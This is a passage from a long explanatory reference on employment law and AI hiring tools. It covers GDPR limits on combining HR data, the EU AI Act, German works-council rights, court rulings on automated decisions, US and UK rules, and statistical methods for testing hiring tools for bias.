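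Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls Connecticut's provision the strictest state provision on employer liability. That seems overstated, because federal law already holds employers responsible for decisions they delegate. The provision does make clear that employers cannot blame their software. Mills also reports that Connecticut employers must now disclose whether AI contributed to certain mass layoffs.

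Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024 that would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of their tools. The state postponed that law and then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new version focuses on informing people and letting them challenge a decision. It may help a rejected applicant correct a wrong employment date, but an explanation given to one applicant can't reveal a gap between groups.

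### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI tools before anyone has proved that they caused harm. It classifies AI intended for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, including tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates. It does the same for AI intended for deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to behaviour or personality, or monitoring and evaluating performance. A tool that performs only a narrow procedural task may be exempt, but not if it profiles people, so most software that scores candidates would be covered.

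The duties for these tools were to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027. The vendor will then have to manage risks, check its training data for possible bias, keep technical documentation, and design the tool so that people can oversee it. The Act also regulates the use of sensitive data to test for bias.

The employer will have to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. The employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and tell applicants when such a system helps make decisions about them. An employer that puts its own name on a tool or modifies it substantially can also take on the vendor's duties.

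One of the Act's rules has applied since February 2, 2025. It bans AI that infers people's emotions at work from biometric data such as facial expressions or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job applicants. Software that infers enthusiasm from a candidate's voice in a video interview would therefore be illegal, but software that judges the wording of a written answer would not fall under the ban, because it does not use biometric data. It is less clear whether the ban covers predicting personality from speech, which the ICO found some British employers doing. A stable personality trait is not an emotion, but a tool may infer the trait from emotions.

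The AI Act gives vendors and employers separate duties, so a regulator doesn't have to show that the vendor acted as the employer's agent. It sets no minimum impact ratio and does not require employers to publish selection rates. Rejected applicants can complain to a regulator and, in some cases, ask the employer to explain the AI's role in the decision. To get compensation, they have to rely on other laws, such as their country's rules against direct and indirect discrimination.

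## Data-protection limits on joining HR data

An employer can break data-protection law by copying records from several systems into one table, even before its model has scored anyone. The main statute in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 25, 2018. It covers almost anything an employer might do with *personal data*, including storing, joining and analysing it. Personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable person. The employer must be able to prove that it complies.

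Suppose the German subsidiary of an American group wants to predict which of its 5,000 employees would do well in a more senior job. It plans to join application records, payroll, training records, building-access logs and email metadata, all of which it collected for other reasons.

### A lawful basis for the prediction

Article 6 lists six grounds for using personal data. Three are realistic here: consent, contract and legitimate interests.

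Consent is a weak legal basis because employees must give it freely, and someone who hopes for promotion may be afraid to refuse. In 2019, Greece's data-protection regulator fined PwC's Greek business €150,000 for wrongly telling staff that it relied on their consent. Employees can also withdraw consent at any time, which would leave gaps in the joined data. If ambitious people agree more often than others, the model will learn from an unrepresentative group.

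The contract ground covers only data processing that the employment contract requires. A company needs bank details to pay wages, but it can fulfil the contract without forecasting anyone's promotion.

That leaves legitimate interests, which requires the company to have a legitimate aim, show that the data are necessary for it, and check that employees' interests do not outweigh it. Choosing good managers is a legitimate aim. Staff probably expect the company to consider their training when it fills a senior job, so training records should pass the test fairly easily, as should the qualifications they listed when they applied. Email metadata and door logs are much harder to justify, because they reveal a person's contacts and daily movements and nobody can do the job without creating them. An employee may object to the use of any of these records, and the company must then stop unless it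 has compelling grounds to continue.

### Reusing data for a new purpose

*Purpose limitation* means that an employer may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging compatibility:

1. the link between the old purpose and the new one
2. the context, especially the relationship between the employer and the person
3. the nature of the data, including whether they are sensitive
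4. the possible consequences for the person
5. safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

The consequences are serious for all five sources, because a low score could end someone's career. The sources differ mainly in how closely their original purpose is linked to the new one and in the context in which the data was collected. A company records training partly to know who is qualified for which work, which is close to the new purpose. It records salaries to pay people and meet tax rules, door entries to protect the building, and email metadata to run the mail system. An employee would not expect a door entry record to affect a promotion two years later.

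The GDPR treats statistical research as compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, if suitable safeguards are in place. The company might rely on this to study whether training is associated with promotion across the workforce. But the recitals, the explanatory text before the GDPR's articles, state that the results should not support decisions about particular people, so the exception does not cover scoring individual employees.

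### How much data, and for how long

*Data minimisation* limits the company to the data it needs. From payroll it might need job grade and time since the last promotion, but not bank details or tax numbers. If each of 5,000 employees badges through a door four times a day for 220 days, the access logs will add 4.4 million records a year. Suppose a model without the logs places 62 of 100 successful managers in its top fifth of candidates, and a model with them places 63. The company would find it hard to argue that identifying one more manager makes the logs necessary.

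The company can't find out how much a data source helps without using it. It could start with the least intrusive sources and test a more intrusive one on a small sample, if it has a specific reason to expect a benefit. Invented records can show whether the software works, but not what predicts success at this company.

Storage limits conflict with training promotion models. To train one, the company has to compare what it knew about people before promotion with how they performed afterwards, perhaps three years later. Italy's regulator advised in 2024 that employers should normally keep email metadata for no more than 21 days if they need them only to run the mail system. An employer that follows such limits will have deleted the raw logs long before the outcome is known. To use them in the model, it would have to keep them specifically for prediction and justify doing so. Deleting rejected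 applicants' files is less of a problem, because those people have no promotion record for the model to learn from.

### Sensitive data that nobody asked for

The GDPR gives stricter protection to *special category data*, which include ethnic origin, health, religion, sexual orientation and trade union membership, but not sex or age. A company with a legitimate interest in using these data also needs a specific exemption, such as explicit consent or a duty under employment law. Consent has the weakness described earlier, and no employment law requires the company to predict promotions.

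In payroll data, sick pay can reveal illness, a deduction for dues can reveal union membership, and in Germany a church-tax deduction reveals religion. The company can remove those columns, but the other sources may disclose the same facts. An access log might record visits to the company doctor, and email metadata might show frequent messages to a union representative.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted the category of sensitive data broadly. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, C-184/20, it ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner can indirectly disclose sexual orientation, and that the stricter rules then apply. In a 2023 case about Meta, it ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the ban on processing sensitive data can apply to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive.

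It is less clear whether a weak proxy counts as special category data. A postcode correlates with ethnicity in many cities, but nobody can deduce a particular person's ethnicity from it with confidence. If every such correlation counted, almost any HR table would be special category data. A model that derives a "health risk" or "union sympathy" score is much easier to judge, because the score is itself a sensitive inference.

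### Why codes instead of names do not solve the problem

The company might use *pseudonymisation*, replacing employee numbers with random codes before it gives the table to its analysts. This reduces the damage from a leak and helps with the compatibility test, but the data remain personal data for the company because it holds the list that connects codes to people. The company will also eventually need that list to match promotion scores to employees.

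Deleting the list might not be enough. Suppose the table still contains job title, site and month of joining, with 50 titles, 10 sites and 120 possible months. That makes 60,000 combinations for 5,000 people. If employees were spread evenly among them, the share with a combination of their own would be about:

(1 − 1/60,000)^4,999 ≈ 92%

Real employees cluster in common jobs and large sites, so the share would be lower, but a manager could still recognise many of them.

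An outside analyst who receives only pseudonymised HR data may have fewer data-protection duties than the company that shares it. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the CJEU ruled that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. The company's own duties wouldn't change, and it would still have to tell employees that it shares the data.

### Assessment, notice and transfer

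Before starting the project, the company must carry out a *data protection impact assessment*, a written analysis of what it plans to do, why this is necessary, how it could harm people and how the company will reduce the risk. EU regulators list nine warning signs and say a project with two usually needs an assessment. This project has at least four: it scores people, combines datasets, monitors behaviour and concerns people who depend on the company for their living. If the risk would still be high after the company's measures to reduce it, the company must consult the regulator before starting.

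The employer must also tell employees about the new purpose before it reuses their data. Employees who read a notice that mentions only "HR administration" would not know that their door entries could affect their careers. They can also generally request a copy of their own scores. In *Nowak* (2017), the CJEU held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, and the same reasoning should apply to a manager's rating of potential. Staff in the EU could usually ask for such ratings, which the retail employees in Benson and colleagues' research never saw.

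Sending the table to the American parent company requires further justification. The GDPR has no general exemption for corporate groups, so each company needs its own lawful basis, although under its recitals a group may have a legitimate interest in sharing data for internal administration. A transfer outside the EU also needs a legal mechanism. For the United States this can be the parent's certification under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, if it covers HR data, or standard contract terms. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €290 million for sending European drivers' data to the United States without adequate safeguards. Uber said it would challenge the decision.

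### Which joins are likely to survive

No court has ruled on this combination of sources, but the rules point to different results for different fields.

| Source | More likely to survive | Unlikely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Completed courses and certificates relevant to the senior job | Courses that reveal a disability or union role |
| Application records | Qualifications and job-related test results of people the company hired | Files on rejected applicants, social-media searches |
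| Payroll | Job grade, time since last promotion | Sick pay, union dues, church tax |
| Building-access logs | Totals for a whole site, used to plan office space | An individual's arrival times and movements |
| Email metadata | Counts for large teams, used to study workload | An individual's network of contacts |

The entries in the middle column for access logs and email would not help the company score anyone. The company could therefore most easily defend a table limited to training, qualifications, grade and perhaps performance reviews. Leaving out the rest may reduce accuracy only slightly, since there is hardly any evidence that email networks identify good managers.

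### Staff records in Workday

The German case behind the Court of Justice of the European Union's *MK v K GmbH* (2024) began when an employer copied more data into a new HR system than it had agreed to. The employer had kept personnel data in SAP software for purposes such as accounting. In 2017 its corporate group introduced Workday, a cloud-based system, as the single HR database for all its companies. The employer copied staff data from SAP to the parent company's server in the United States to prepare for the change.

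The works council, an elected body that represents employees, had agreed to a test phase. The agreement of July 3, 2017 listed the data the employer could transfer: names, a staff number, start dates, place of work, the name of the company, and phone and email details. It also prohibited using Workday for HR management, including appraisals, during the test. But the employer also sent salaries, private contact information, marital status, nationality, and tax and social security numbers.

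The chairman of the works council sued for €3,000, arguing that the employer still used SAP for its real HR work and could have tested Workday with dummy data. The lower courts dismissed his claim, and Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the CJEU for guidance.

The German provision at issue allowed employers to process staff data, even special category data, on the basis of a collective agreement. Article 88 of the GDPR lets countries and collective agreements set "more specific rules" for employment. The German court asked whether such an agreement also had to satisfy the GDPR's general rules, and whether judges should defer to its negotiators.

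The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on December 19, 2024 that agreements between employers and works councils must comply with Articles 5, 6 and 9 of the GDPR, which set out the basic principles, the lawful grounds for processing and the rules on special category data. Article 88 exists to protect employees, so the two sides can't use it to get around those duties. The court accepted that negotiators usually know the workplace well, but they might also trade away protection for economic or practical reasons. National judges must therefore be free to examine fully whether the processing is necessary, and must disregard any clause that fails that review. German labour courts had previously given the two sides considerable leeway, according to the law firm CMS's *European Court of Justice*.

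An agreement with the works council therefore wouldn't make it lawful for the promotion model to score people on their email contacts. Such an agreement can't lower the data-protection standard, though it can restrict the employer further or describe safeguards in detail.

The Federal Labour Court gave its final ruling on May 8, 2025 (Bundesarbeitsgericht, *8 AZR 209/21*). It held that sending the extra data was unnecessary and therefore unlawful, and that the chairman was harmed by losing control over his information. The court awarded him €200 but ordered him to pay 14/15 of the costs of both appeals, which matches the share of his claim that failed.

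FGvW's *Employee's claim for damages due to employer's data protection violation* explains that the chairman told the court he no longer disputed the transfer of the data on the agreed list. The judges therefore did not test whether the agreement itself met the GDPR. In *Germany*, Fiedler questioned whether the court had missed the opportunity for a landmark ruling.

Few people will sue for €200 if they risk paying most of the legal costs. Still, if 5,000 employees each won that amount, their employer would owe €1 million. Staff can also seek an order to stop the processing, according to the law firm FGvW.

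### What a works council can block

Under section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce or use technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it covers most HR software. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. An employer that goes ahead without an agreement risks a court order to stop.

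The promotion model would also give the works council other rights. The council must approve general principles for assessing staff and guidelines for selecting people for promotion or transfer. Since 2021, the law has stated that the guidelines need this approval even when AI helps to draw them up. When the council has to assess AI, the law presumes that it needs an expert, and the employer pays.

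These rights cover the monitoring system, and German courts do not agree that they extend to data protection as such. *EuGH*, a German note on the Workday case by the law firm CMS, cites a December 2024 decision by the Higher Labour Court of Hesse that they do not extend that far. A works council can still refuse a system that would monitor people too closely, and it has a general duty to check that the employer obeys laws that protect staff.

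Dutch employers also need their works council's consent for rules on handling personnel data and for systems that monitor staff. In France, an employer must consult the elected staff committee before introducing new technology, but the committee has no general veto.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An employer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When relying on contract or consent, the employer must let the person get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. Tighter conditions apply to decisions that use special category data.

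Under EU regulators' guidance, an automated first sift might be necessary to enter into a contract if, for example, a company receives tens of thousands of applications for a job and can't realistically find suitable candidates without one. The German company would have more trouble using this argument for promotion, because it already knows its 5,000 employees and their managers can assess them.

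The CJEU's ruling in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 7, 2023) made it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final choice, which many employers assume is enough. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but kept the details secret and argued that the bank had made the decision.

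The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. Otherwise people would have no effective protection, because the bank doesn't know how the score works and the agency, which does, would have no duty to explain it. By the same reasoning, a vendor that scores job applicants may be making automated decisions if employers rarely depart from its scores.

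The court set no numerical threshold. Suppose the promotion model puts 100 of 500 candidates on a "high-potential" list, and a committee promotes 45 people from the list and five from the other 400. Nine in ten promotions then go to people the model favoured. The committee could have reached this result without opening the other files, or by reading everything and finding that the model was usually right. A regulator would need to know what committee members read, how long they took and whether they had the authority to disagree with the model's list.

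In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case in which Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role had been little more than symbolic. Courts could reach the same conclusion about human review of employers' scoring systems.

### The right to an explanation

People subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. The CJEU explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on February 27, 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check suggested that she couldn't afford it.

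The court ruled that the company responsible for the assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complicated formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow it. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the company claims that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

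In the graduate-hiring example at the beginning of this reference, applicants who scored above 65% got an interview. To give such an explanation, the employer could tell a rejected applicant that she scored 62%, that her career gap lowered the score, and that without the gap she would have scored 71% and got an interview. She could then argue that the gap was irrelevant to the job or that the employer had recorded it by mistake.

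A person's right to this information is clearest when the decision falls under Article 22. If a recruiter considers the score but makes a genuine choice, the applicant can still ask for her data but has a weaker claim to learn how the model works. This gives employers some incentive to describe their tools as advisory.

### Fines for watching staff

Regulators have mostly penalised employers for monitoring staff and keeping excessive records, not for using predictive models. In October 2020 Hamburg's data protection authority fined the clothing retailer H&M €35.3 million because managers at a service centre in Nuremberg had recorded details of employees' private lives since at least 2014. Team leaders held "welcome back" talks with employees returning from holiday or sick leave and wrote down their holiday activities or symptoms. Some also noted family problems and religious beliefs they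 heard about in casual conversation.

Up to 50 managers could read these notes. The company combined the notes with work assessments to build profiles that it used in employment decisions. Staff discovered the files in October 2019, when a configuration error made them visible across the company for a few hours. H&M apologised and offered compensation. Combining private facts with performance data to make decisions is close to what the five-source model would do, although H&M used no algorithm. Joining records also creates the risk that one mistake, such as this configuration error, can expose everything at once.

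The Amazon case in France is more favourable to employers. Warehouse staff carried scanners that recorded their work, and according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, Amazon had about 6,200 employees and 21,000 temporary workers in its French warehouses in 2019. CNIL, the French regulator, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million in December 2023. It objected in particular to three indicators:

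- a warning when a worker scanned two items less than 1.25 seconds apart while storing them
- a record of any period of more than ten minutes in which the scanner was idle
- a record of shorter inactivity around breaks

France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, reduced the fine to €15 million on December 23, 2025. It found all three indicators lawful because they served legitimate aims and did not intrude excessively on workers' privacy. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court saw the rapid-scan warning as a way to catch storage errors and found that it did not force workers to keep a particular speed.

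But Amazon had kept every indicator for 31 days, for purposes including planning work, advising staff, moving them between tasks and evaluating their performance. The court ruled that Amazon had not shown why it needed each indicator for that long. ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026) describes the fault as keeping the data without distinguishing between them. Amazon did not contest other breaches, such as failing to inform temporary workers properly and poor security for video surveillance.

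The judgment suggests that an employer can collect detailed data for an immediate, specific task and still break the law by keeping all of it in case it proves useful. It doesn't make 31 days a universal limit, but a company that stored years of access logs to train a promotion model would find that hard to defend.

### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

The UK kept the GDPR's main rules when it left the EU, so a British employer would face most of the same obstacles to joining the five sources. The ICO applied those rules to access records in February 2024, when it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to check the attendance of more than 2,000 staff. Serco had not shown that it needed biometric data when it could have used ID cards or fobs.

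Since February 5, 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed employers to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most lawful grounds, including their legitimate interests. Employers must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. The old restrictions on automated decisions still apply mainly to those that use special category data.

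A British branch of the German company could more easily let software draw up its promotion shortlist, but it would still have to justify every source in the table. The change also affects the employers in the ICO's research that had treated a superficial check as human review. They may no longer need an exemption from a general ban, but they owe applicants these safeguards.

### California's rules for staff and applicants

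California's privacy law covers employees and job applicants of larger businesses. A business may use personal information only as reasonably necessary and proportionate for purposes that people would expect or that it has properly disclosed. That could restrict the use of door logs in promotion decisions, although the test is less developed than the GDPR's. Unlike the GDPR, the law doesn't require a lawful basis for using personal information.

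The state privacy agency's 2027 rules on automated decisions cover hiring and promotion, but only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To stay outside the rules, an employer needs a reviewer who understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the duties of notice, explanation and opt-out apply.

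An employer does not have to offer an opt-out from a hiring tool if the tool assesses only a person's ability to do the job, works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. This exception does not mention promotion, but an employer can offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision instead of an opt-out.

In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill on automated decisions, which HR Dive reported would have covered hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. He objected that it required notice for even harmless tools and, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*, that it overlapped with the privacy agency's rules. California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026) records that he signed a successor, SB 947, on September 30, 2026. The law will bar employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss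 people from July 1, 2027.

CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that SB 947 also requires human review, notice and access to data when an employer relies primarily on such a system for those decisions. SB 947 would therefore not cover a promotion score unless the employer also used the score to decide whom to dismiss.

### Are applicant scores consumer reports?

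The United States has no general federal privacy law for employees. The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* are instead relying on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. It regulates *consumer reports*, which include information about a person's character or personal characteristics that an outside agency supplies to help an employer decide whether to hire them. Before obtaining a report, an employer must tell the applicant and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of it, the employer must give them a copy so they can dispute errors.

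Two job applicants filed the suit on January 20, 2026. They allege that Eightfold secretly compiled dossiers and rated applicants' "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the software allegedly labelled people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone had read their applications. The case has since moved from a California state court to federal court.

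Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". The source of the data could be decisive. If the software only evaluates the résumé an applicant sent to an employer, Eightfold can argue that the software is a tool the employer uses on its own records. If the software adds information from elsewhere and Eightfold sells the result, the company looks more like a reporting agency.

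A 2015 decision by a federal magistrate judge in California may help Eightfold. LinkedIn offered a search that found people who had worked with a job candidate and might give a reference. Mintz's *California District Court Holds That LinkedIn’s “Reference Searches” Function Is Not a* (2015) describes the ruling that the results were not consumer reports. But LinkedIn's search did not score the candidate, so the comparison is limited. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, took the plaintiffs' view in 2024, advising that algorithmic hiring scores can fall under the Act. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, as Built In notes, but the statute did not change.

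The plaintiffs could win damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. For 100,000 applicants with one violation each, damages would total $10 million to $100 million. A ruling for the plaintiffs would probably not apply to a company that builds a promotion model from its own files, because no outside agency would be supplying a report.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed several GDPR amendments as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A separate proposal in the package, which amended the AI Act, became law in July 2026. It did not change the GDPR, so employers still have to follow the existing text.

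One proposed amendment would change the definition of personal data so that information is not personal for an organisation that has no realistic means of identifying anyone from it. In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to reject the amendment, warning that it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. The change might help an outside analyst, but not the German company, which would still hold the list of names.

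Another proposed change would clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make automated screening of applicants easier to justify. The Commission also wants to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to the usual balancing test and an unconditional right to object. If employees objected, the company would have to remove their records from the promotion model.

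A further change would let organisations refuse or charge for access requests when people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Employees often request their files during a dispute with their employer. If courts treated such requests as abuse, rejected candidates could lose one of the few ways to obtain their scores before deciding whether to sue.

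## Testing for bias with little data on protected groups

To calculate an impact ratio or compare error rates, an employer has to know which applicants belong to which group. European privacy law restricts the collection of this information, so it can be hard to tell which fields are proxies for group membership. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) gives an example based on a real Dutch audit. A government body looks for student-grant fraud using type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. None of these fields records ethnicity, and the body can only find out whether they act as proxies for it by comparing them with data on ethnicity.

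EU equality directives protect six characteristics. Employers can test for bias by two of them, sex and age, under the GDPR's ordinary rules because neither is special category data. Testing for bias by disability, religion or belief, ethnic origin or sexual orientation requires special category data, as does testing for bias against women of one ethnic group. Paired-résumé experiments do not need this data because the tester invents the applicants, but they miss most proxies for protected characteristics.

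### Article 4a of the AI Act

Employers have had an exception for bias testing since July 27, 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added it to the AI Act as Article 4a. The regulation also deleted an earlier version of the exception, Article 10(5), six days before that article was due to apply.

The exception in Article 10(5) covered only companies that develop high-risk AI, so a vendor of hiring software could have used it, but an employer that bought the software could not. Article 4a keeps the vendor's exception and adds another for employers, as well as for developers and users of AI that is not high-risk. Van Bekkum had noted the earlier gap in the case of a Dutch dating app. The national human rights institute told the company to remove bias from its algorithm, but dating apps are not high-risk, so no exception let the company use the data it needed to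 do so.

Only the vendor's exception is still tied to the duty to check training, validation and testing data for bias. So, read literally, Article 4a lets the employer, but not the vendor, use ethnicity data to test a tool's real decisions. Employers don't have to use the exception.

Any use of sensitive data must be *strictly necessary* to detect and correct bias. Van Bekkum draws on EU case law to explain that this means choosing the least intrusive method that works, for a precisely defined goal. An employer would have to decide which groups and which decisions it wants to check, and couldn't collect everyone's ethnicity if a sample would do. Six further conditions apply:

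| Condition | Effect on an employer testing a hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Other data would not work | It must first consider anonymised or synthetic data |
| Technical limits on reuse, and up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation | It can't let the data reach recruiters or the hiring model's inputs |
| Strict, documented access controls | Only authorised staff with a duty of confidentiality may see the data |
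| No transfer to other parties or access by them | It can't send applicants' ethnicity to the vendor |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is first | It can't keep the data in case it proves useful |
| Written reasons | Its records must explain why the test needed sensitive data |

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 10(5)'s version of these conditions into questions for developers, such as whether a log records who opened the data, when and why.

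The European Union justifies the exception on the grounds that detecting bias serves a substantial public interest by protecting people from discrimination. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported the extension in principle. They accepted that using sensitive data carries risks, but reasoned that undetected bias could harm everyone the system later assesses.

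They also objected that the draft required only that the use be "necessary", and the final text restored strict necessity. For AI that is not high-risk, they wanted the use limited to cases where bias could do sufficiently serious harm. The final text limits it to bias likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. This is narrower than the draft but sets no explicit threshold of seriousness.

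EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by a network of digital rights groups and allies such as Amnesty International, opposes the change altogether. It warns that sensitive data will become a normal part of AI development, and that advanced AI tools can re-identify people in pseudonymised data. It also points to a gap in oversight of systems that are not high-risk, since most of the AI Act's duties don't apply to them. That objection is less relevant to hiring tools, because most are high-risk, but those duties won't apply to them either until December 2027. Until then, data-protection authorities will mainly be responsible for supervising them.

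### What American employers already collect

US employers routinely ask staff for their race and sex. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, have had to send the EEOC an annual form called the EEO-1. The form gives the number of workers of each sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*).

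On July 21, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 for a proposal to end the requirement. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify their workforce. Critics replied that the agency would lose a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026). The EEOC has used the data to set enforcement priorities and inform some investigations.

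The form counts employees, not applicants, so employers can't calculate selection rates from it. An employer that wants to test a hiring tool for bias has to ask applicants for demographic information too, and many decline to answer, as the New York audits showed.

### Who answers the question

LinkedIn has race and ethnicity data for only about 6% of its US members, who volunteered it in a survey. In *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), all at LinkedIn, report that these members are not a random sample. The team considered correcting for this statistically but did not believe the results would be reliable enough to act on.

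Missing answers distort a bias test most when applicants' decision to state their ethnicity depends on whether they were selected. Suppose an employer selects 30% of white applicants and 40 of 200 minority applicants (20%), so the ratio of selection rates is 0.67. Half the white applicants state their ethnicity, whether or not they were selected. Among minority applicants, 60% of those selected state theirs, but only 40% of those rejected do. The employer then sees 24 selections among 88 minority applicants, or 27%, and calculates a ratio of 0.91.

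### Guessing ethnicity from names and addresses

Some companies infer ethnicity instead, as the ICO found at British recruitment suppliers. LinkedIn uses a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines two sets of US census figures:

P(group given surname and postcode) = P(group given surname) × P(postcode given group) ÷ the sum of this product over all groups

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are black and 40% are white, and a black American is twice as likely as a white American to live in a certain postcode. Someone with that surname and postcode has a 75% chance of being black, because (0.6 × 2) ÷ (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.75.

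The formula assumes that, within an ethnic group, surname and address are unrelated. Badrinarayanan and colleagues point out that this is often untrue, since Asian Americans named Kim are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in Los Angeles's Koreatown. The method also works less well for younger people, who make up many of the applicants for entry-level jobs.

Guessing applicants' race can badly distort an impact ratio, even when the guesses are fairly accurate. Suppose an employer selects 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 35 of 100 black applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.70. Its software mislabels 13% of each group, the overall error rate that HireVue's researchers reported for their own software. It therefore labels 130 white applicants as black, more than the 87 black applicants it identifies correctly. The measured ratio is 0.88, so a selection process that fails the four-fifths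 rule appears to pass.

LinkedIn uses the probabilities as weights instead of assigning each person to a group, so a selected applicant with an 80% chance of being black counts as 0.8 of a black selection and 0.2 of a white one. To compare the two approaches, suppose the method correctly gives 200 applicants an 80% chance of being black and another 800 a 5% chance, and everyone else in the calculation is white.

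| How the tool selects | True ratio | Each person assigned to the likelier group | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% of black and 50% of white applicants, whatever their name or address | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 30% of the first 200 and 50% of the other 800, whatever their race | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

In the first row, both approaches understate the gap, weighting more so than assignment. In the second, where the tool penalises names or addresses themselves, weighting gives the exact gap and assignment overstates it. An employer usually doesn't know which row describes its tool, so it can't simply correct the result.

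In Europe, a guess about a particular person's ethnicity is probably special category data too, so guessing doesn't avoid the rules on such data. The AI Act also bans systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to categorise individuals by race. The text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. This exemption might cover some bias tests, but an employer that guessed applicants' ethnicity from interview videos would be taking a legal risk.

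### A third party and encrypted computation

Applicants may be more willing to disclose protected characteristics to someone other than the employer. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the Spanish job site InfoJobs, designed a system in which candidates give their data to an independent body, such as a research centre. They expect this consent to be more defensible than consent given to an employer, provided that the independent body asks for it after candidates know their result and the employer never learns who agreed.

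The third party doesn't keep the answers either. It hides each one by splitting it into two numbers, which are meaningless apart. Suppose three selected applicants are coded 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means membership of a minority group:

| | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 | Applicant 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's number | 59 | 17 | 34 | 110 |
| Third party's number | −58 | −17 | −33 | −108 |
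| Sum, which nobody sees for an individual | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The two organisations combine only their totals, so they learn that two of the selected applicants belong to the group, but not which two. The real system uses a more elaborate form of this technique, called *secure multi-party computation*, to calculate selection rates and other metrics. People who decline to answer get dummy numbers, so the employer can't tell them apart from those who answered.

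InfoJobs ran the software on about 1.8 million applications from the first half of 2024 in 46 minutes, which is good evidence that the computation is practical on a large scale. But the trial used only age and gender, which the site already held, and InfoJobs acted as the third party itself, so it doesn't show how many people would disclose their ethnicity to an outside body. The privacy guarantee also fails if the two organisations pool their numbers.

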